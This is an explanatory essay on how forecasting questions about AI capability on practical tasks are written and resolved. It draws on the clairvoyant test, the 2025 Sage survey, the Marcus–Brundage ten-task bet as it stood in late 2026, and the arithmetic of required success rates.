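# Forecasting AI capability with sets of practical tasks: how the questions are written and how they are settled

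## Why forecasters ask about practical tasks

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, worded so that someone can later give it a definite answer. Declaring that answer is called resolution, and the written rules for it are the resolution criteria. Many forecasting questions in AI are about a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a set scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. A forecaster predicts what the best score will be on a given date, and on that date somebody looks it up.

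Some forecasters want to know when AI will be able to do something useful, so they ask about practical tasks rather than benchmarks, such as planning a party, writing a legal brief, or making a short film. A task bundle is a list of such tasks that together represent a broader ability. "Will an AI system be able to plan a party by the end of 2027?" is much harder to settle than a question about a benchmark, though it looks simpler. Its author has not said how big the party is, how much people may help, how often the plan has to work, or who decides whether the party was good.

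### The clairvoyant test

A forecasting question should be clear enough that someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it at once, without asking what its author meant. This test comes from decision analysis, which applies formal models and probabilities to important decisions. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, then at Stanford Research Institute, described it in a November 1972 conference paper, which Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

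They described how an analyst should interview an expert to elicit a probability. Before the interview, the analyst checks whether a clairvoyant could give the uncertain quantity as a single number without asking for clarification. The price of wheat in a given year fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether the analyst means the buying or selling price. They considered the closing price of durum wheat on 30 June 1975 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange specific enough, though this wording still leaves the amount of wheat to the exchange's conventions.

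The same checklist requires that the quantity matter to the decision, and this second requirement often conflicts with the first. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) spoke of a "clairvoyance test" and described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Tetlock is the psychologist whose Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament organised by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone or the intentions of Vladimir Putin, but no tournament can score a forecast about either. Spanish bond yields are something a tournament can score, but on their own they are weak evidence about the eurozone.

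Tetlock's remedy was to group small questions into clusters. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, forecasters might predict a clash with Japan around contested islands, Chinese defence spending, sales of drones and other things that each bear a little on the larger question. Margaret Levi, a political scientist at the session, objected that each event might have its own local cause and that the set might not add up to an aggressive China. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that a cluster shifts the probabilities one way or the other. He also described a way to avoid defining "aggressive", which he credited to Drazen Prelec of MIT. Forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will judge, at the end of the next year, that Russia has become more aggressive.

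A task bundle is a cluster of this sort, so Levi's objection applies to it too. A system might plan the party and make the film without having the general ability that whoever wrote the list had in mind. Using questions that are easy to settle instead has its own drawback. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that earlier attempts to produce questions automatically relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited the questions' diversity and usefulness.

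### Three ways a question fails

In 2019 a group of forecasters published the AI Forecasting Dictionary, a set of shared definitions for AI terms, along with a database of 76 questions about AI progress. The dictionary's guide, *Best practices for question writing*, lists common failures. Three of these also occurred in a survey for 2025 by Sage, the group behind the website AI Digest. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI for the survey.

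The simplest failure is a term with several meanings. The guide's examples are "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "hardcoded knowledge", but ordinary words can be ambiguous too. Sage asked for the best "performance" on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its o3 model. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), that was the best of five attempts at each problem. The organisers rejected it and accepted only single-attempt scores, because an engineer at work generally has no access to the hidden tests needed to pick the best of five.

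Criteria can also fail to cover an outcome. Suppose a question resolves as yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do, and an article then finds this in some settings but the opposite in most others. The criteria don't determine the answer. Sage had a similar problem after asking whether OpenAI would rate a model as "High" for persuasion risk by the end of 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April of that year, and the organisers had to annul the question, which means cancelling it because nobody can apply its criteria fairly. OpenAI had also changed how it tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and AI Digest at first expected to declare its question about those risks ambiguous too. That question resolved as yes in the final results, which appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict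 2025 AI progress*.

Finally, an event can satisfy a question's wording without being the kind of event the question was meant to cover. *Best practices for question writing* adapts an example from the Good Judgment Project, on whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill people. The question writer had a military clash in mind, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would also have counted. Another example is "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" The answer would be yes if a government took over Ford for its car factories, because Ford has a division that researches self-driving cars. Sage encountered this problem with its question on the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. During the year, xAI acquired the social network X, which brought in revenue unrelated to xAI's AI products. AI Digest announced that it would estimate xAI's AI revenue separately.

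Longer definitions would have solved the problem with SWE-bench, but they would hardly have helped with the other two cases, since few question writers in late 2024 would have thought to include a rule for xAI buying a social network.

### A score or a task

Questions about AI's ability to use a computer can be based on a benchmark or a practical task. Sage asked forecasters for the top score that any system would reach by the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of some 360 small jobs on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. A task question about the same ability might be whether an AI system can organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. This is one of ten tasks that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, chose for 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

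The OSWorld score is much easier to check. Past scores are also available, so a forecaster can extend a trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suspects that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they lack good data. Scores can still be revised or incomplete. Epoch AI changed its OSWorld result for 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and its result for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, covers only five of them, although Sage had asked about all seven. These difficulties are small compared with judging the party, where somebody has to decide whether a late cake or one forgotten allergy makes the whole attempt a failure.

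Benchmarks, however, become less useful once the best systems score near the maximum, because further gains are hard to detect and may not mean much. Epoch AI cites analyses estimating that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so the last few points of a score partly reflect errors in the test. Test items, or very similar ones, also end up in training data, and a system may then succeed from memory. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, treat both problems as recurrent. They add that formats chosen for easy scoring can change what a test measures, as when multiple-choice questions let a system guess.

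The larger worry is that a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a model performs in practical use. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Nobody can estimate the model's chance of solving a particular easy or hard problem from that average, and it predicts performance poorly even on other mathematics benchmarks. It is unlikely to predict performance on legal briefs any better. Epoch AI has a similar reservation about RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI research. The problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A system could do very well on RE-Bench and still be unable to do a researcher's work.

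Better analysis can recover some of the information lost in an average score. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 test items on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, and used the ratings to predict which items a model would solve. The predictions were fairly accurate even on benchmarks not used to fit them. But all the items had answers that a grader could mark, so the evidence doesn't cover work such as organizing a party, where other people reply late or change their minds.

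Tasks and benchmarks share a weakness, which is that an answer can depend on whether anyone runs the test. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds, where so few people were entering the yearly competition that a forecaster did best to consider their interest and ignore the game's difficulty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced the RE-Bench result for 2025, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested. The problem is worse for practical tasks, since hardly anyone stages a birthday party to test an AI. Some authors therefore add a feasibility clause, which counts a task as done if existing AI could do it at a stated cost, even if nobody has tried.

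### What happened to forecasts for 2025

Cotra's forecasts erred in opposite directions on benchmark scores and real-world results. She answered the Sage survey on 13 December 2024 and reviewed her answers a year later in Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, where o3, announced a week after her forecast, raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%. Her revenue forecast was far too low. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December revenue times 12) to grow from about $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but Sage's figure for December 2025 was about $30.5 billion. She remarks that this is the reverse of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate usefulness.

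Cotra doubts the baseline, though. She believes she made her forecast by multiplying the revenue figure Sage supplied for 2024, which included OpenAI's revenue as of August. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion. A friend who looked into it and Epoch AI both put the true figure for the end of the year at about $6.4 billion. Cotra's forecast implied growth by a factor of about 3.8, which would give roughly $24 billion from that base. That is about a fifth below the outcome, while her actual forecast was 44% below it, so the outdated baseline may explain about half of her miss.

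The other respondents shared her error on revenue. On benchmarks the median forecast did well, as Epoch AI's figures show:

| Question | Level at time of survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
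| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Cotra came third among all the respondents, so she was not a careless forecaster. The baseline doesn't explain the whole group's miss either. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and Epoch AI calculates that tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

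This is a reason to ask about something besides scores. It is weaker evidence for asking about practical tasks in particular, because revenue depends on prices and sales as well as on what AI can do, and Sage's survey included no practical tasks for comparison. Cotra's error on capabilities also changed direction. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. A time horizon here is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is estimated to succeed 50% of the time. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

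### The parts of a task question

To pass the clairvoyant test, a task question must specify five things. The first is the tasks themselves, and the second is the success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the system meets the required standard. The success rate matters because a system that plans one good party in ten tries is of little use to a parent.

The author also has to say what help the system may have, including elicitation, a scaffold and an inference budget. Elicitation is the effort people put into getting the system's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated tries. The scaffold (or harness) is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The inference budget is the money or computing power the system may use while attempting a task. If there are several tasks, a count rule sets how many the system must do, such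 as all four or eight of ten.

Forecasting questions also need a judge, even in a survey like Sage's that uses published scores. Eli Lifland was in charge of resolving that survey's questions and therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Practical tasks leave a judge more to decide. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisited her ten tasks for 2026 five months early and found one result more ambiguous than she had assumed.

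## Choosing the tasks

A task bundle is a sample, so it is useful only if success on it is evidence of success at other work. Ten kinds of legal document would make a poor list, because a system that can write one can probably write most of the others. Tasks that need different skills are more informative. Forecasters also learn little if every task is easy or every task is nearly impossible, because they know the results in advance.

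Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on a curated set of tasks is not enough to show it. Developers can also prepare for a list of tasks once it is public. An author can make this harder by listing kinds of task instead of single tasks. For example, the task could be to summarise a film that comes out next year, which nobody has discussed yet, instead of *Casablanca*. A system could summarise *Casablanca* without understanding it, because thousands of people have discussed the film online.

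The list also has to stay informative until the deadline, and lists of things that current AI gets wrong tend to become outdated. Gary Marcus, the third author of that article, is a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI who has published several such lists. In Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that OpenAI's later GPT models quickly overcame most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Authors can also overlook a trend. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerns two people who bet that no more than one of a set of milestones would occur by the end of 2025. One of them later wrote that he had not thought carefully about the milestones, and that when he chose them, existing trends already suggested he would lose.

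### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. By their count, an ordinary adult could do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The levels in this table follow the order of their list.

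| Task | Level | In Marcus's 2022 offer to Elon Musk? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Yes, in a shorter form |
| Read new mainstream novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations (invented facts) | Ordinary adult | No |
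| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | No |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert | Yes |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient | No |
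| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient | No |
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient | Yes |

The AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. Some of the levels are debatable. For example, a later amendment requires biographies and obituaries that match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. Professionals write the newspaper's obituaries, so few ordinary adults would pass.

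If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%. According to the post, the odds are a sign of Brundage's confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both men also promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result determines only who picks the charities.

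The two men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Ten specialised programs that each did one task would not be, so they added a condition that the tasks should not need ten completely separate systems. Some tailoring is acceptable, because a person would also have to study films and scripts before writing a good screenplay, but building a system from scratch for a single task is not. The judges may consider how general the successful systems are, but the post sets no maximum number of systems, so the judges would have to decide whether two systems that did four tasks each were general enough.

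Marcus's agreement to this is in some tension with his later article, which treats success on curated tasks as insufficient evidence of general intelligence. But evidence can be strong without being sufficient, and most entries on the list describe a kind of task, such as playing almost any new video game, without specifying the exact test.

Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This made the bet easier to agree on but narrowed the range of abilities that the list represents. Four of the ten tasks consist of writing prose or scripts, and none involves dealing with several people over weeks, as planning a party does. In the comments, a reader who works in IT support suggested a task of that kind,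 in which an AI would do everything an IT department does for a month without human help, including troubleshooting, updating software and planning for updates that go wrong.

### Where the list came from

The oldest part of the list dates from 2022, when Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes the terms. Marcus compiled five tasks with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and for Musk to win, AI had to do at least three of them. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Musk did not reply. Four of the five tasks reappeared in the 2024 bet, two of them almost word for word. The fifth, working as a competent cook in any kitchen,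 was left out because the 2024 bet excluded physical tasks.

In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. This time Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the bet to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not take up this offer either. In *superhuman agi is not nigh*, which lists tasks for AI, Marcus conceded that AI might do some of them by the end of 2025 but doubted that it would do all of them.

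This history helps explain why the 2024 list is so demanding. Marcus and Brundage took their criteria from two of Marcus's essays, one about AGI and one about matching leading humans. Prize-winning books and discoveries are a reasonable test of Musk's claim that AI would surpass every individual person, but a much stricter test of AGI, which many people understand as roughly the ability of a typical adult. Several readers made this objection as soon as the bet appeared, and one remarked that Marcus had got a good deal. The 2022 list required no prize-level work, and AI needed to complete only three of its five tasks for Musk to win.

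### Which tasks decide the bet

Three of the ten tasks, those on books, screenplays and scientific discoveries, refer to a prize. Brundage needs AI to do at least eight tasks to win, so it must do at least one of these three.

Counting by level gives the same result. Six tasks are below the top level, so even if AI does all six, it needs at least two of the top four. Converting proofs can be one of the two, but the other must be a prize task. If AI fails one of the six easier tasks, it needs three of the top four, and if it fails two, it needs all four. If it fails three, Brundage loses the bet.

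Alexander thought that Brundage had accepted terms too favourable to Marcus. In a post that the wiki page *Miles Brundage* reproduces, he contrasted Marcus's public view that modern AI is mostly hype with terms that require Nobel-quality science. He worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but fail to write a Pulitzer-quality book, letting Marcus claim victory over the optimists. Brundage's position is a little better than this suggests, because AI could fail at both the books and the screenplays and still reach eight tasks by doing everything else. But one more failure, such as putting invented facts in its obituaries, would lose him the bet, even though most people would find the Nobel-level discovery far more important.

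### Where the tasks stand in December 2026

On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus wrote that AI had solved approximately zero of the tasks. The next day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten as far as he knew, and that he would like to see whether OpenAI's new model could make progress on them. He did not go through the tasks one by one in either post. Brundage does not appear to have published his own count. The judges' eventual count may differ from Marcus's, because the bet's feasibility clause also covers tasks that nobody has tried.

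The evidence is strongest for converting proofs. On 20 November 2026, after both of Marcus's verdicts, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The formal version of the proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. It has 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* quotes a joint statement in which the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, say they have full confidence in the proof.

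The task in the bet is slightly different, because it starts from proofs that other mathematicians have published in ordinary prose. But Alpöge and Claude formalised their argument without assumptions, so they also had to formalise any earlier result it used that was missing from the library. A system that can do this can very probably convert an ordinary research paper. Marcus and Brundage had also made the task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt criticised it. The papers must now build on existing formal libraries or require only limited further reading, and the standard is 20 successes out of 20. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills – and then suddenly changed his mind* reports that Litt has since conceded a separate bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

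**Nobel-calibre discoveries** are harder to assess, as the Riemann proof shows. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to accept a theorem as a scientific discovery. They would also have to call the proof paradigm-shifting, though mathematicians do not yet understand why it works. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects reactions from mathematicians. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all, while the Fields medallist James Maynard thought it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

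Another requirement is little or no human involvement. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician over several months. In his own announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit. He says that he chose the general direction by finding a simpler setting to imitate, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Even by this account, he was too involved for the proof to meet the requirement.

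OpenAI's results from October 2026 may fit this requirement better. The company released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and its model used an average of about three hours of computing per question, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #189*. So little computing suggests that people did little work on each problem. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might not carry over to fields where a computer can't check the answers. A discovery in medicine or chemistry would normally require somebody to run experiments, and the bet does not specify whether a laboratory technician counts as human involvement.

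For **video games**, the closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules a player has to work out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a specially built harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. It needed fewer actions than human players on 96% of levels. Since the bet permits some tailoring, the higher score may be the relevant one. But the puzzles are closed and deterministic (the same action always has the same effect), while a new commercial game may involve fast reactions, other players and hours of story. The part of the task about original puzzles therefore looks close to done, but whether AI can play "almost any" game remains open.

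**Code** shows the difference between difficult work and ill-defined work. The Riemann proof is itself code, and its 17.4 million lines far exceed the 10,000 the bet requires, so length is no longer the obstacle. But Lean rejects any faulty step in a proof, while a system has no comparable check on whether it has understood a non-expert's description of an app. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The number of lines is also a crude measure of difficulty. A reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that an operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and that 10,000 lines in one programming language can do far more than 10,000 in another. AI probably passes if the program is easy and clearly described, but may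 well fail if the program is hard.

The evidence on legal briefs is thin. Live Science quotes Niko Grupen, head of applied research at the legal AI company Harvey, who praised GPT-6 Astra for noticing unsupported assumptions in legal documents. His comment comes from OpenAI's launch announcement and doesn't address whether the model invents cases, which is what the task depends on. Another reader noted that the bet sets no required success rate, so one brief without a false citation might be enough. If so, the task has almost certainly been done, but nobody has shown that a system can meet a stricter standard.

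The film and novel tasks are probably within reach of AI. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The film task is harder, since the system has to follow pictures and sound and know when to laugh. Some films also leave their plots open on purpose. A reader asked Gary Marcus about the ending of *No Country for Old Men*, where viewers disagree about whether the killer murders the hero's wife. Marcus replied that if he were a judge, he would accept an answer that gave the considerations on each side.

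**Biographies and obituaries** are harder than they look, because one invented fact can spoil an otherwise good text. In September 2026, Marcus still named making things up as a weakness of AI. The task rules out "obvious hallucinations that aren’t grounded in reliable sources", an odd phrase that led a reader to ask how a hallucination could be grounded in a source at all. The most natural reading is that every factual statement needs a reliable source.

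The remaining tasks are Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, for which there is no evidence comparable to the results in mathematics. The standard is also unclear, since "Pulitzer-caliber" does not require an actual Pulitzer Prize. Brundage's most likely way to reach eight is therefore for the judges to accept an AI theorem as a Nobel-calibre discovery, and for AI to convert the proofs and do all six of the easier tasks to their satisfaction. AI has another year to improve, but he needs nearly every uncertain case to turn out in his favour.

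### The bias towards tasks that are easy to specify

AI has done best on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as proofs and puzzle games. The clairvoyant test favours these tasks, which is a problem for anyone writing a task list. An author who drops every task with an unclear standard of success will tend to keep the ones that are easier for AI.

AI is likely to improve faster at tasks whose answers a program can check, because developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones, and the model can check its own work and try again. Marcus attributes much of the progress in mathematics to this. Mathlib contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics, written over several years by at least hundreds of people, and fields such as medicine and business have nothing like it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes,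 is far more alarmed by the Riemann proof than Marcus is, but he too expects its methods to carry over to things that "you can definitely test".

A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that half of the work in an occupation has a clear standard of success and half does not, and that AI succeeds at 90% of the clear tasks and 40% of the unclear ones. Its success rate on the whole job is 65%. If nine out of ten tasks on the list are clear, its expected success rate on the list is 85%. The list overstates AI's success rate by 20 percentage points, which is the excess share of clear tasks (90% minus 50%) multiplied by the gap in success rates (90% minus 40%). The bias disappears if the list has the same mix of tasks as the job, or if AI does equally well on both kinds.

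In 2026 some AI evaluation researchers applied this reasoning to time horizons. To estimate a model's time horizon, researchers collect tasks that take people different lengths of time and measure how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If length captured nearly everything that makes a task hard, the model would succeed about as often on messy two-hour tasks as on tidy ones, and it would not matter which they collected. But if messiness makes tasks harder for AI regardless of length, and researchers mostly collect tidy tasks because those are easier to write and score, the estimated time horizon will be too long for ordinary work.

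Researchers can test this by rating each task for messiness and checking whether the ratings predict failure among tasks of the same length. But the test cannot show how much messiness matters if the collection contains hardly any messy tasks. The critics therefore want researchers to record several properties of each task, such as what the work would cost, how long it takes in a real setting and how much help people gave the AI. This would make gaps in the collection easier to see, though a forecast based on eight properties is harder to interpret than one based only on task length in hours.

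Vague tasks are hard to score. If two judges disagree about whether a party plan was good, the result depends partly on who the judge was, and adding many such tasks may replace a known bias with a lot of noise. This is a serious problem, especially when money is bet on the result. But a question can leave the task open and still be precise about the judging. In Prelec's method from the previous section, forecasters predict the verdict of a panel. An author could likewise name three event planners in advance and count the plan as a success if two of them would use it. Judges may still be harsh or inconsistent, but an author can measure that by having them judge plans by human planners as well.

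Authors can also bias a list in the other direction by collecting tasks that AI currently fails. Such a list understates what AI can do, and later models may soon succeed at those tasks, as they did with Marcus's lists. Picking out successes afterwards is also misleading, because nobody counts the failed attempts. Mowshowitz makes this point about mathematics. Until November 2026 a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems suited it, but people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades earlier. For the same reason, OpenAI's 90 solutions are more informative as 18% of a list of 500 than as 90 separate announcements.

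A practical safeguard is to draw the tasks before deciding which are easy to score. An author could take 100 jobs at random from an event-planning firm's records, try to write criteria for each, and publish how many had to be dropped because they couldn't be scored. If the author drops 40 and AI succeeds at 90% of the other 60, it has done 54 of the 100 jobs. Its true total is between 54 and 94, depending on how it would have done on the 40 dropped jobs.

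## How often the system must succeed

The sentence "AI can write a legal brief" might mean that an AI system has written a good brief once, that it writes a good one more often than not, or that it does so reliably. A system that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has probably written a good brief at least once, but it usually fails and no lawyer could depend on it. If a question is only about whether AI "can" do something, the judge has to decide which meaning applies.

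### From one success to twenty in a row

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts succeed is p^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 20%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. One bet on image generators used this kind of rule, requiring one good picture in ten. If a question instead requires six successes in ten, a system with a 20% success rate has a 0.6% chance of passing.

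| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least 1 in 10 | Chance of at least 6 in 10 | Chance of 20 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.2% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 36% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |

A rule that requires one success in ten attempts cannot separate a system that fails half the time from one that hardly ever fails. A rule that requires 20 successes in 20 attempts almost always excludes a system with an 80% success rate, which many people would find useful. If a question sets no limit on the number of attempts, even a 1% success rate is enough, since 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

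Real attempts are often not independent, because a system is better suited to some tasks than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would have produced at least one success on 99.9% of the tasks. In practice, extra attempts would probably have raised the share of tasks with at least one success to about two-thirds.

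"More often than not" can refer to the average success rate over all attempts or to the share of tasks on which a system usually succeeds. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from AI results and counted a task as done if the model succeeded in at least half of its trials. Under that rule, a model that succeeded in exactly half its trials on every task would score 100%, although its average success rate would be 50%.

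### The 20-of-20 proof test

In the bet between Marcus and Brundage, only the proof-conversion task has a required numerical success rate, which is 20 out of 20 on papers from different areas of mathematics. The tasks on novels and code include the word "reliably" but don't define it.

A system that converts 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of converting all 20 and passing. To have an even chance, a system needs a success rate of about 96.6% (the twentieth root of one half). If the rule allowed one failure, the 95% system's chance would rise to 74%. Spreading the papers over different areas also makes the test harder for a system that is excellent at algebra but very poor at geometry, because a random draw might include very little geometry.

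A pass would be good evidence of reliability, but 20 papers are too few to show that a system is close to perfect. A system that converts 86% of papers correctly has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right, so a perfect score rules out success rates below about 86% at the 95% confidence level.

The amendment doesn't specify how many times the AI may try each paper, and this could matter more than the choice between 19 and 20. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so a system can detect many of its own failures and try again. A system that succeeds on 80% of tries has a 1.2% chance of passing with one try per paper. With three independent tries per paper, it converts 99.2% of papers and has an 85% chance of passing. The system may still fail on some papers every time, which would make extra tries less useful. Lean also can't detect whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, so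 a person still has to compare them.

### The dishwashing robot

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, their 2022 bet against rapid AI progress, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu set a more detailed reliability rule for one milestone. A robot must be able to wash dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet without breaking any. Its error rate must be below 1% across full loading-and-unloading tests, and the dishes must start in natural positions so that nobody can program the movements in advance. An error is anything that would have a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in an ordinary setting, so a dropped plate counts even if it survives.

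The robot must also take less than 120% of the average human time. If people average ten minutes for a load, the robot has to finish in under twelve. For the human average, the two men cite a blog post that timed people doing the job. Without a time limit, a developer could reduce errors by making the robot move extremely slowly.

The evidence must be a public video or report that gives the malfunction rate and enough information to calculate the time for at least ten dishes. But Barnett and Besiroglu set no minimum number of tests. A robot that handles 20 loads without an error has a measured error rate of zero, which is below 1%, but a robot that makes an error in 5% of loads would have a 36% chance of handling 20 in a row without one.

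A robot must complete about 300 loads without an error to show with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 1%. A robot with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 0.99^299 chance, just under 5%, of completing 299 loads without an error. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three says that after n tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. Another milestone in the same bet requires Tesla's self-driving system to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, for which the rule gives 300,000 miles without a major mistake.

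Good robots would often fail such a test too. One with a true error rate of 0.5% comfortably meets the standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 loads without an error. Testers can allow one error if they run about 473 loads. At twelve minutes each, 300 loads take 60 hours, which a robotics company could manage but would be unlikely to do for a demonstration video.

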